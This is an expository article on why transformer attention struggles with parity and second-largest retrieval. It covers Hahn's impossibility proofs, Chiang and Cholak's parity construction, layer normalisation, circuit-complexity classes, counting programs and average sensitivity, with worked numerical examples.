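# Why attention-based models struggle with parity and with finding the second-largest item

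## Parity, the maximum and the second-largest item, and what an attention head computes

Current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer takes in a sequence of items, such as words, digits or list entries, and keeps a vector of numbers for each. It passes information between items by attention, which takes a weighted average of their vectors, using weights that the network computes from the items themselves.

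A transformer combines information from different items only through attention, which takes a weighted average, so the whole network is liable to do badly at whatever a weighted average does badly. Researchers study this with tasks simple enough to analyse completely. Among the oldest is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, used parity and bracket matching to prove the first formal limits on attention. Finding the largest or second-largest item in a set is difficult for attention in a different way, because the network must locate the one input that holds the answer, whereas parity depends equally on every input.

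### The three tasks on one list

Take three items. Each has a priority, which ranks it against the others, and a bit.

| Item | Priority | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Parity doesn't depend on the priorities. The list contains two 1s, so the answer to "is the number of 1s odd?" is no. Flipping any one of the three bits changes the answer to yes. Flipping any single bit changes the answer for a list of any length, so parity has the highest possible average sensitivity (the expected number of bits in a random input that change the answer when flipped alone). Hahn uses "parity" for strings with an even number of 1s, while others use it for strings with an odd number, which only negates the answer.

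Parity arises in ordinary logic, as Hahn points out, because the truth of a statement under repeated negations depends on whether the number of "not"s is even or odd. A short program can solve parity with one bit of memory by reading the string from left to right and flipping the bit at every 1. A transformer layer has no such running memory and processes all the items at once.

In maximum retrieval, the answer is a property of the item with the highest priority. Here that item is B, and its bit is 0. Flipping the bits of A and C doesn't change the answer, but raising A's priority from 2 to 4 makes A the maximum and changes the answer to 1. The answer is one item's bit, but which item that is depends on every priority. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) observes that a model that can find the maximum of any subset of a set has learned the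 complete order of that set, since the subsets include all the pairs.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call a function sharp if its output can be expressed using a constant number of its inputs, however many there are. The maximum is sharp because it equals one of the inputs. The average is not, and by the same definition neither is parity. Sharpness describes only the output, not the computation needed to decide which input to report.

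Second-largest retrieval is the same task applied to the second-largest item, A, which has bit 1. It is also sharp, but the largest item must now be excluded. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, describes the maximum as the item that no other item outranks. By the same reasoning, the second-largest is the item that exactly one other item outranks. A method that only finds the maximum cannot distinguish the second-largest from the items below it.

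Finding the second-largest item is harder to split into parts than finding the maximum. The maximum of a set is the larger of the maxima of its two halves, but the second-largest item can't always be found from the second-largest items of the halves. For example, the second-largest items of {9, 1} and {5, 4} are 1 and 4, while the second-largest item of the whole set is 5, so we need to keep the top two items from each half. *Learnable Commutative Monoids for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the mirror-image task, finding the second-smallest number, as a test because it fits poorly with the usual fixed ways of pooling a set, such as taking the sum or the maximum.

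### One attention head, step by step

An attention head is the unit that does the averaging. It starts from a query, a vector that sets the criterion for the search. It multiplies each item's vector by a learned matrix to get a key, which it will compare with the query, and by another learned matrix to get a value, which it will pass on. The rest takes three steps:

1. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key. The result is the item's attention score, *s*.
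2. Softmax turns the scores into weights. It divides every score by a temperature *T*, takes exponentials, and divides each by their total, so that item *i* gets the weight exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*). The weights are all positive and sum to one.
3. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products. That sum is its output.

For maximum retrieval on the list above, let each item's key be its priority, its value be its bit, and the query be the number 1. The scores then equal the priorities, 3 for B, 2 for A and 1 for C. At temperature 1 their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 30.19, and dividing by that total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.25 the scores become 12, 8 and 4, and the weights become 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003.

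| Temperature | Weight on B | Weight on A | Weight on C | Output (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.663 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.335 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| towards 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. A gap of one point makes one weight 2.7 times another at temperature 1, and 55 times at temperature 0.25. Vaswani and colleagues built a fixed temperature into their design by dividing the dot products by 8, the square root of the 64 entries in each key. They suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where the gradients used in training almost vanish.

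At temperature 1 the head's output, 0.335, still rounds to the right answer, but this depends on the list being short. Adding nine copies of A leaves B as the maximum, with its score still a full point ahead, but lowers B's weight to 0.21 and raises the output to 0.79, which rounds to 1. At temperature 0.25 the output for the longer list is 0.155, which still rounds to the right answer. The decay of every weight as the list grows is called dispersion.

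Lowering the temperature does not help the head pick out the second-largest item. With these scores, A's weight is at most a third at any temperature. It is close to a third when the weights are nearly even and falls towards zero as they concentrate on B. A head whose scores rise with priority can either favour the top item or weight all the items about equally.

As its temperature approaches zero, softmax becomes hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring item. In real softmax, as *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) notes, a weight can be exactly 0 only if the network masks the item out, and exactly 1 only if there is just one item to attend to. Theorists still use hard attention because it makes the computation discrete and easier to prove things about. Its two versions handle ties differently. Unique-hard attention chooses one item even when several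 share the top score; in Hahn's version, it picks the first. Average-hard attention, which *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) defines as the zero-temperature limit of softmax, divides the weight equally among the tied items.

If all the scores are equal, average-hard attention returns the average of the whole input, which a network can use to count, whereas unique-hard attention returns only one item. A theorem about unique-hard attention may therefore fail for average-hard attention and for softmax.

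Practitioners train with soft attention because it works better with gradient descent. Hahn adds that trained heads often concentrate on one or a few positions anyway. This is the main reason to expect results about hard attention to be relevant to real models.

### From a head to a transformer

A transformer layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, so that one can average broadly while another picks out a single item. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads. In self-attention, each position in the sequence supplies its own query and gets back its own average. The layer adds the result to the position's existing vector. Some transformers let each position attend to the whole sequence, while those that generate text mask out the later positions.

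A feedforward network then transforms each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds constants, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. This step can compare, threshold and recombine information already at a position, but it cannot bring in information from other positions. For a yes-or-no task, the model computes its answer from the vector at one position, often the last, so that fixed-size vector must contain all the information needed for the answer.

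Additional layers let a network compare items in more than one round. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) quantify the benefit in *InfoFlow* with a task that asks for the smallest value of a certain function over all pairs of items. In a two-layer network, the first layer finds the best partner for each item, and the second takes the best of those results. This requires only one head per layer, and the number of parameters does not grow with the length of the sequence. A single layer can compare each item with the sequence only once, and Yu and colleagues prove that the number of parameters it needs for a given precision grows exponentially with the length.

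A similar plan can find the second-largest item. A first layer sends the highest priority to every position. The feedforward network at each position compares that number with the position's own priority and lowers the position's score if they match. A second layer then selects the highest remaining score. This works exactly with hard attention, but with softmax the first layer sends a weighted average of priorities dominated by the maximum, so the comparison has to tolerate some error.

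### Counting needs even weights, selecting needs concentrated ones

The simplest way for a head to use all the bits at once is to score them equally. Each of *n* items then gets the weight 1/*n*, and the head returns the fraction of 1s, which is two thirds on the example list. Chiang and Cholak (2022) stress in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that with *k* ones among *n* inputs, attention yields *k*/*n* and cannot return the count *k* itself. The fraction is enough for some tasks. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) point out in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that one layer with one head can compute majority, which is whether more than half of the bits are 1, by averaging evenly and comparing the result with one half.

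Parity is much harder to compute from the same average. If 500 of 1,000 bits are 1s, the average is 0.500 and the parity is even. Changing one 0 to a 1 raises the average to 0.501 and makes the parity odd. Changing another raises the average to 0.502 and makes the parity even again. The feedforward network after the head has to produce an answer that switches every time the average changes by 0.001.

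An ordinary feedforward network can compute parity for any one length. Chiang and Cholak describe a 1986 construction by Rumelhart and colleagues in which the first layer has one unit for each count from 1 to *n*, which tests whether *k* is at least that count. The second layer adds the results of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. On the example list, *k* is 2 and the sum is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which means even. But such a network for 1,000 bits has 1,000 of these units, and it doesn't work for 1,001 bits.

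Concentrated weights fail at parity in the opposite way. A head that puts all its weight on one bit returns that bit, and its output stays the same when any of the other 999 flips. Eight such heads return at most eight of the bits.

Because heads in the same layer can differ, a transformer can average with some and select with others. Both get harder with length, but at different rates. Going from 10 items to 1,000 makes the change one item causes in the average a hundred times smaller. For selection, Mohsenvand writes that the margin (the score of the right item minus that of its closest rival), divided by the temperature, must exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of items. To keep half of the weight on the winner when its rivals are tied, that ratio has to rise only from 2.2 to 6.9 over the same range, though fixed weights will still fail to meet the requirement at some length. Vaswani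 and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that averaging reduces the network's "effective resolution", and offered multiple heads as the remedy.

### Expressivity, learnability and size generalisation

Published results on these tasks seem to conflict. Some papers report that transformers can compute parity, and others report that they cannot. Most of the conflict goes away when we identify which of three properties each result is about.

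Expressivity is whether some setting of a model's weights solves the task. Researchers establish this mathematically, by finding a setting that works or proving that none exists. The interesting claims concern a single network of fixed size that must handle inputs of every length, since a large enough network can store a lookup table for any one length. For example, Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer computes parity at all lengths and that two layers suffice.

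Learnability is whether training finds such a setting. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little to reduce the error on examples, but it isn't guaranteed to reach a solution that a mathematician can write down. In the clearest case, Chiang and Cholak built a transformer for parity by hand and checked that it answered perfectly on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but they could not train one to do the same. Hahn and Rofin (2024) set out to explain this gap in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that parity is unlearnable on long enough inputs.

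Size generalisation is a trained model's ability to stay correct on inputs larger than any it met in training. For strings, researchers usually call it length generalisation. A model can pass the first two tests and fail this one. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers learned to report the first bit of a string, a task that looks trivial, on short strings but then had difficulty with longer ones. Much the same happens with finding the maximum.

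The three properties require different evidence. A failed training run is weak evidence about expressivity, because a solution may exist that training missed. A construction is weak evidence about what training will produce. An impossibility proof is stronger because it also rules out learning, but it applies only to the model it describes, which often has hard attention or some other simplification.

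*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) checked seven theories of what transformers can do against separate experiments on learning and on length generalisation. Theories that assume unique-hard attention imply that transformers cannot compute majority, yet small softmax transformers learned it and stayed correct on strings eight times longer than those in training. The same theories correctly predicted failure on parity, but probably for the wrong reason. The networks could not fit even their training examples, which suggests that the obstacle lay in training. Overall, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to the fact that theorists usually show a task is easy by constructing a solution by hand, which training may never find.

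Their comparison covers models that answer in a single pass. A transformer that writes intermediate results on a scratchpad before answering can in principle carry out any computation, including the one-bit program for parity, so a limit proved for a single pass does not necessarily apply to a model that works step by step.

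## Proofs that attention loses parity on long strings, and the constructions that answer them

Hahn's 2019 paper, published in a journal in 2020, proves two results on parity. The first is that a fixed-size transformer with hard attention gives wrong answers on long strings. The second, weaker result is that a softmax transformer's confidence in its answers falls towards that of a coin toss as strings get longer. Chiang and Cholak responded in 2022 with a softmax transformer that recognises parity at every length, although with the low confidence Hahn had predicted.

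### Hard attention misses some of the bits

The hard-attention theorem makes few assumptions about the network. The number of layers and heads must be the same at every string length, and each head must select a single item, taking the earliest if several tie for the top score. The network may use any position encoding (numbers that mark each item's place in the string) that doesn't depend on the bits. The weights can be any size, and the arithmetic can be exact.

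Hahn proves that, under these conditions, fixing a small share of the bits can make the output independent of nearly all the others. For any share above zero, such as 10%, we can fix at most that share of the bits in every long enough string so that the output depends on at most *c* of the remaining ones, where *c* does not grow with the length.

For example, suppose a single head gives every 0 a score of zero and every 1 a score equal to its position in the string. If we fix the last bit to 1, it always gets the highest score, so the head returns the same result whatever the other bits are.

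The full proof has to do this for every head at every position, and it removes one layer at a time. For one head and one possible query, we rank the positions by the highest score that either value of their bit could give them. If we fix one of the top *k* positions to the value that earns its highest score, no position below the top *k* can win, so the head can only choose among *k* positions. Fixing bits separately for each head would use up the whole string, because the number of heads grows with the number of positions. Hahn therefore first fixes the bits that affect many heads at once, then sets a random share of the remaining bits to 0 or 1 and shows that at least one of the random choices restricts all the remaining heads. Each position's vector after the first layer then depends on a bounded number of bits, so we can treat these vectors as the inputs to a network with one layer fewer,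 and repeat.

Once the output depends on only *c* bits, the network can't compute parity. A long enough string has more than *c* free bits, so at least one of them has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the network is wrong on one of the two strings.

The same argument shows that the network is wrong on half of the strings that contain the fixed bits. These are a tiny share of all strings, though. If we fix 100 bits out of 1,000, only one string in 2¹⁰⁰ matches. The theorem alone therefore rules out perfect accuracy, but not above-chance accuracy on random strings. It also applies only at enormous lengths. If 90% of the bits stay free, the bound *c* in Hahn's proof exceeds 10⁵⁰ bits for a network with only two layers and one head per layer.

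Hard attention can handle tasks in which a few bits determine the answer. To check that a string contains only 1s, a head can look for a 0, since a single 0 determines the answer. Hahn's argument covers any task for which fixing some constant fraction of the symbols can never determine the answer. Majority is an example, since fixing a third of the bits is never enough. Parity is the extreme case, because every bit must be fixed to determine the answer.

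### With softmax, one bit moves the output by about 1/*n*

Softmax gives every input some weight, so no bit drops out completely. Hahn instead limits how much any one bit can contribute. Suppose that all of a head's scores lie between −*A* and *A*. One item gets the most weight when it scores *A* and all the others score −*A*, and its weight is then

exp(2*A*) / (exp(2*A*) + *n* − 1).

With *A* = 2, one item can have at most 86% of the weight among 10 items, 5% among 1,000 and 0.05% among 100,000. For long inputs the limit is proportional to 1/*n*.

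Flipping a bit changes the vector at that position and also its score, which slightly alters all the attention weights. Each effect changes a head's average by an amount of order 1/*n*, though Hahn's written proof covers only the first. After the first layer, the vector at the flipped position has changed by a constant amount and every other vector by an amount of order 1/*n*. The next layer again gives the flipped position a weight of order 1/*n* and averages the small changes elsewhere, so the changes at the other positions stay of order 1/*n* through any fixed number of layers.

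The result needs the following assumptions:

- The layers, heads and weights stay the same at every length.
- The scores are bounded. This holds if the weights and the position encodings are bounded.
- The output comes from a position other than the flipped one. Hahn reads it from a marker at the end of the string.
- The feedforward networks and the final output function are not infinitely steep, so their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their input. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity.

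The arithmetic can have unlimited precision.

This affects training through the cross-entropy loss, which for a yes-or-no question is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A model that is certain and right has a loss of 0 bits, and one that gives each answer a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit.

Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parity, so the model should give "odd" a high probability on one and a low probability on the other. But if the two probabilities can differ by at most δ, the average loss on the pair is at least 1 − log₂(1 + δ). The model reaches this minimum when the probabilities differ by δ and lie equally far on either side of one half. The minimum is 0.86 bits for δ = 0.1, 0.986 for δ = 0.01 and 0.9986 for δ = 0.001. Flipping the first bit pairs up all the strings of a given length, so the bound also applies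 to the average loss over all of them. As the length *n* grows, δ goes to zero and the minimum average loss approaches one bit per string.

Hahn states the theorem for a slightly different task, predicting the next symbol of a random string that can end only after an even number of 1s. Predicting well requires knowing the parity so far. As the strings get longer, the attention model's loss converges to that of a model that uses only the overall frequency of each symbol.

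The constants are large here too, because the proof multiplies the 1/*n* by a factor that contains exp(2*A*) and grows exponentially with the number of layers. With *A* = 2 and two layers, this factor exceeds 150 million, so the bound is of little use for strings shorter than 150 million symbols. Hahn accepts that a transformer may do well on short inputs, but concludes that the number of layers and heads, or the size of the weights, must grow with the input length to keep the loss low. Hahn writes that the results "need not constitute conclusive evidence for practical limitations".

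The theorem also doesn't limit accuracy. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 makes no mistakes, even though its loss is almost one bit. Hahn explains that a limit on accuracy would be hard to prove, because showing that softmax transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas perfectly would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory.

### A transformer that recognises parity at every length

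Chiang and Cholak showed that perfect accuracy is possible with a two-layer transformer whose weights they set by hand. It counts the 1s, finds the position whose number equals the count, and checks whether that position is odd or even. The position encoding includes a number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones, so the network doesn't have to build the rapidly switching function that makes parity hard for a feedforward network.

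For example, the string 10110 contains *k* = 3 ones. The network adds a start marker at position 0, where it will read its answer, so there are *n* = 6 positions, numbered 0 to 5.

1. **Input.** Each position's vector records its symbol, its position divided by the length (*i*/*n*), and the +1 or −1 for even or odd.
2. **Counting.** One head gives every position a score of zero, so each gets a weight of 1/6. The average of "is this a 1?" is 3/6, or *k*/*n*. The average of "is this the start marker?" is 1/6, which gives the network 1/*n* for use in the next step. Every position receives both numbers.
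3. **Marking position *k*.** At each position, the feedforward network calculates *k* − *i* − 1, *k* − *i* and *k* − *i* + 1, all divided by *n*, and replaces negative results with zero. It then adds the first and last of these and subtracts twice the middle one. The result is 1/*n* where *i* equals *k* and exactly 0 everywhere else. Here it is 1/6 at position 3.
4. **Reading off odd or even.** In the second layer, one head gives odd positions a score of *c* and even positions −*c*, and another head does the opposite. Both average the marks from step 3, and the network subtracts the result of the second head from that of the first.

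| Position *i* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *i*/*n* | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| *k*/*n* | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight, head favouring odd (*c* = 1) | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 |
| Weight, head favouring even (*c* = 1) | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 |

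The head that favours odd positions returns 0.294 × 1/6 = 0.049, and the other returns 0.040 × 1/6 = 0.007. The difference, *s*, is about 0.042. Because *s* is positive, the answer is "odd", which is correct. A sigmoid output converts *s* into a probability of 0.511 for "odd". Flipping the fourth bit to get 10100 moves the mark to position 2, which changes *s* to −0.042 and lowers the probability of "odd" to 0.489.

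The mark depends only on the count, so it doesn't matter that position 3 holds a 1. The construction's counting idea comes from the 1986 feedforward network, which marks every position up to *k* and subtracts the even ones from the odd ones. That subtraction would fail here when *n* is odd. There is then one more even position than odd, and because attention weights must add up to one, the two groups no longer cancel.

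When *n* is even, the size of the output is

*s* = ± 2 tanh(*c*) / *n*²,

with a plus sign if *k* is odd and a minus sign if it is even. One factor of 1/*n* comes from the mark, which is itself only 1/*n*, and the other from averaging over *n* positions. Making *c* larger hardly helps, because tanh(*c*) never exceeds 1. For odd *n* the formula is more complicated, but the sign is still correct and *s* shrinks at the same rate.

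| Bits in the string | *n* | *s* for an odd string (*c* = 1) | Probability of "odd" | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0.042 | 0.511 | 0.970 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.00015 | 0.500038 | 0.99989 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 0.50000038 | 0.9999989 |

The gap shrinks faster than 1/*n*, the slowest rate Hahn's lemma allows. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability rounds to exactly one half by *n* = 10,000, although the sign of *s* can still give the right answer. Chiang and Cholak measured their network's loss on 1,000 random strings at each length, and it approached one bit, as the lemma predicts.

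Chiang and Cholak's position encoding includes *i*/*n*, so the number for a given position changes with the length of the string. They concede that this isn't standard but point out that it is very easy to compute.

### Layer normalisation restores the confidence, but only in its ideal form

Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which keeps the vectors at a steady size. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant. The original definition had no ε, but every implementation Chiang and Cholak know of includes it to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

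Without ε, layer normalisation can enlarge a tiny output to full size. Chiang and Cholak store every number together with its negative, so the mean is always zero and subtracting it changes nothing. They then add a layer that sets everything except the output *s* and its negative to zero. Dividing by the square root of the variance gives the same result for every *s* of the same sign, however small. For example, if the vector contains only *s* and −*s*, the variance is *s*² and any positive *s* gives 1 and −1. The output layer can multiply this result by any constant to bring the loss as close to zero as we like at every length. Chiang and Cholak prove that the same extra layer works for any transformer that uses this form of layer normalisation and already gives the right answers.

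This doesn't contradict Hahn's lemma, which assumes that no part of the network is infinitely steep. Layer normalisation without ε is infinitely steep at zero, because even a tiny change in *s* from negative to positive moves the result from −1 to 1.

When ε is included, the lemma applies again. The table shows the result of applying the step to a vector that contains only *s* and −*s*, with the values of *s* from the previous table and ε = 0.00001, the value in Chiang and Cholak's training runs.

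| *n* | *s* | Normalised, ε = 0 | Normalised, ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.042 | 1 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 1 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 1 | 0.0005 |

Chiang and Cholak found the same pattern in their full network. When ε was zero, the loss didn't depend on length. When ε was nonzero, layer normalisation lowered the loss, but it still rose towards one bit on longer strings. They conclude that how confident a network can be may depend on such small details, so confidence is a poor measure of what an architecture can express. They also propose multiplying all scores by log *n*, which helps heads that must select a single item.

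### Parity among the circuit classes

Circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the logic circuits that can solve them, gives a general answer to how much precision a transformer needs for parity. Circuits are a natural comparison because a transformer with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of parallel steps, as a circuit of fixed depth does.

The circuit classes AC⁰ and TC⁰ both require a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. AC⁰ circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. TC⁰ circuits use threshold gates, which test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is above or below a given value.

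Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that AC⁰ does not contain parity. Their proof relies on fixing a few inputs, which determines the output of many gates, because a single 0 determines the output of an AND gate and a single 1 that of an OR gate. Hahn borrowed the idea of fixing inputs but needed a new way to find suitable ones, because the older arguments don't apply to networks that compute with real numbers.

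TC⁰ contains parity, because threshold gates can carry out the calculation of the 1986 feedforward network.

Hard attention that selects a single item stays within AC⁰, a result Altabaa and colleagues credit to Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022). Such a head selects an item if no other item beats it, which is an AND over pairwise comparisons and involves no counting. Because parity is outside AC⁰, this gives a second proof that such transformers cannot compute it.

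Softmax attention can count by averaging its inputs with equal weights, but the average is useful only if it is stored with enough precision. To tell *k*/*n* from (*k* + 1)/*n*, the network must represent numbers in steps no larger than 1/*n*. That takes about 10 bits for 1,000 inputs and 20 for a million, so the number of bits needed grows like log *n*. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) proves that a number of bits proportional to log *S* is also enough to recover the parity of a count from evenly weighted attention over *S* items.

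Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that softmax transformers with this much precision stay within TC⁰, because threshold circuits of fixed depth can carry out the additions and divisions that attention requires. This upper limit does not rule out parity, which is in TC⁰, but Chiang and Cholak's construction was needed to show that a transformer can compute it. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) shows that transformers can compute every function in TC⁰ if the input also contains enough filler symbols. Its construction gives each gate of the circuit its own position, and attention brings that position the outputs of the gates that feed it.

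They also prove that softmax is again limited to AC⁰, and so cannot compute parity, if the number of bits stays fixed as the input grows. The difficulty is in adding up the inputs. With four bits before the point and four after it, the largest possible value is about 15.94. If any larger result is cut back to this maximum, adding up the 1s in a string gives 15.94 whether there are 100 of them or 101, so the total no longer shows whether the count is odd or even.

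This result depends on how the hardware handles overflow. London and Kanade assume that any result above the maximum is set to that maximum, which they consider a reasonable approximation of practice. If the total instead wrapped around to the start, the network would fall into a larger class than AC⁰, and a total that wrapped around after every second 1 would equal the parity.

For ordinary 32-bit models, the fixed-precision theorem is mostly of theoretical interest, since 32 bits exceed log *n* at almost any realistic length. It is more relevant to models that use 8-bit, 4-bit or smaller numbers to save memory. According to London and Kanade, the precision of the numbers that pass through the network matters most. A model that stores only its weights at low precision can keep the power of TC⁰, provided that its feedforward networks can still apply exact thresholds.

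### Counting programs cannot express parity

A third way to describe transformers is to write programs that convert into them. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, define a small programming language called C-RASP. Its basic operation counts the positions, up to and including the current one, that satisfy a condition. Programs can also add, subtract and compare counts and combine conditions with "and" and "not". Every C-RASP program converts into a softmax transformer that gives the same answers on strings of any length and counts with evenly weighted attention.

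Majority is easy in C-RASP because a program only has to count the 1s and 0s and compare the totals. For parity, a program would have to test whether a count is even, and C-RASP has no operation for that. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves in two steps that no combination of comparisons can replace the missing operation.

The first step considers strings that consist of one repeated letter, such as *aaaa*. A condition that looks only at the letter is true everywhere or nowhere, so a count of it equals either the current position or zero. A sum of such counts therefore follows a straight line, which crosses any constant at most once, so comparing the sum with a constant gives the same result from some position onwards. The same argument then applies to conditions built from those comparisons and to counts of those conditions, through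 every level of the program. The program therefore accepts all sufficiently long strings or rejects all of them, so it cannot tell even lengths from odd ones.

The second step rules out parity even for a stronger version of C-RASP, in which a program can also use the remainder of each position when divided by a fixed number and look at positions a fixed distance away. The proof replaces each *a* with a 1 surrounded by a fixed number of 0s. If the spacing is chosen to suit the program, every 1 has the same surroundings, so these extra abilities provide no new information. A program that recognised parity on the padded strings could then be turned into one that recognised even length on the original strings, which the first step rules out.

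Chiang and Cholak's network avoids this limit because every position receives the total count *k* and compares it with its own index. In C-RASP, each position has only the count up to itself, so only the last position has the total. The last position cannot then look up position *k*, because the conditions a program counts may not depend on the position doing the counting.

The failure of C-RASP programs on parity shows that counting and comparing are not enough to compute it. It doesn't prove that softmax transformers fail, because C-RASP programs are a subset of what those transformers can do. Conversely, Yang and Chiang prove that transformers with fixed-precision numbers can be rewritten as C-RASP programs. These transformers therefore can't compute parity either, which agrees with London and Kanade's theorem.

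| Model | What it can express | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention that selects one item | within AC⁰ | impossible |
| Softmax, fixed number of bits, totals cut back at a maximum | within AC⁰ | impossible |
| Counting programs (C-RASP) | strictly within TC⁰ | impossible |
| Softmax, number of bits growing like log *n* | within TC⁰ | possible |

### Keeping the gap open at every length

Hahn's lemma assumes bounded scores, so a network can also avoid the shrinking gap by letting its scores grow with the length of the string. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) do this in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, with three layers and a position encoding that doesn't depend on the string's length.

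The first layer averages a chosen list of position numbers, which gives every position the logarithm of the length. The second layer uses that logarithm to score the 0s so low that together they barely affect its average, which leaves a number that depends on 1/*k*, where *k* is the count of 1s. Each position uses this number to compute a score that is highest at position *k*. The third layer multiplies these scores by a factor that grows with *n*, so that almost all the weight goes to position *k*, and reads the +1 or −1 stored there. The output stays within one third of +1 when *k* is even and within one third of −1 when *k* is odd, so the gap between the two cases doesn't shrink as strings get longer.

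Because there are finitely many strings of each length, the proof shows that a large enough factor exists for every length, but it gives no limit on how fast the factor must grow. Kozachinskiy and colleagues provide one in their 2026 four-layer construction. Its position encoding grows no faster than a fixed power of the position, and the network works whether or not each position can attend to later ones. The score at position *k* exceeds every other score by an amount of order *n*⁶, and the output stays within 0.1 of +1 or −1.

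This scheme also needs high precision. When *k* is of the same order as *n*, the score calculation adds and subtracts terms of order *n*⁹ to find a lead of order *n*⁶. At 1,000 bits the arithmetic must keep about nine significant digits, while 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven. The digits needed grow in proportion to log *n*, the same rate as in the circuit results.

| Construction | Layers | Position encoding | Output gap as *n* grows |
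|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak, no layer normalisation | 2 | depends on *n* | shrinks as 1/*n*² |
| Chiang and Cholak, layer normalisation with ε = 0 | 3 | depends on *n* | constant |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | independent of *n*, no limit on growth | constant |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | independent of *n*, polynomial growth | constant |

Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity on long strings, even with unlimited precision and attention scores of any size. Each bit adds one of two fixed amounts to the numerator and denominator of the fraction that a head computes, and the answer depends on a fixed number of comparisons between such fractions. A theorem about polynomials limits the average sensitivity of any such function to the square root of *n*, apart from logarithmic factors. Majority, which one layer can compute, has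 an average sensitivity of about 25 on 1,000 bits, while parity has an average sensitivity of 1,000.

A softmax transformer with two or more layers can express parity at every length, but only if something in it grows or sharpens to offset each bit's shrinking effect. Its precision must grow at least in proportion to log *n*, and even then its confidence fades unless it also has scores that grow with length or a normalisation step without ε. A network with fixed weights, bounded position encodings and standard layer normalisation has neither, so its loss on parity must approach one bit as strings get longer, whether its weights were set by hand or learned by gradient descent.

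## Why training rarely finds parity: sensitivity and narrow minima

We can picture the loss as height in a landscape with one dimension for each weight. Training moves downhill from a random start towards a low point, or minimum. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer that computes parity on long strings sits in a minimum so narrow that almost any tiny change in the weights moves it out. Their proof links how strongly the answer depends on the input bits to how strongly it depends on the weights.

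### The average sensitivity of parity and majority

The sensitivity of a function *f* at a string *x* is the number of bits that change the answer when flipped alone. Averaging over all 2ⁿ strings of length *n* gives the average sensitivity,

as(*f*) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ (number of positions *i* with *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x* with bit *i* flipped)).

For three bits we can work it out by hand.

| Strings | Sensitivity of parity | Sensitivity of majority |
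|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 0 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 3 each | 2 each |
| 011, 101, 110 | 3 each | 2 each |
| 111 | 3 | 0 |
| Total over 8 strings | 24 | 12 |
| Average | 3 | 1.5 |

In 001, flipping either 0 gives a string with two 1s and changes the majority, while flipping the 1 gives 000 and leaves the majority at 0. In 000, no single flip changes the majority.

Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so parity on *n* bits has an average sensitivity of *n*. In majority, a bit matters only when the others split evenly, which happens in about 0.8/√*n* of random strings. Majority's average sensitivity is therefore about 0.8√*n*, or about 25 for 1,000 bits. A function of *k* fixed bits has an average sensitivity of at most *k*, because the other bits never matter, and the parity of those *k* bits reaches this limit.

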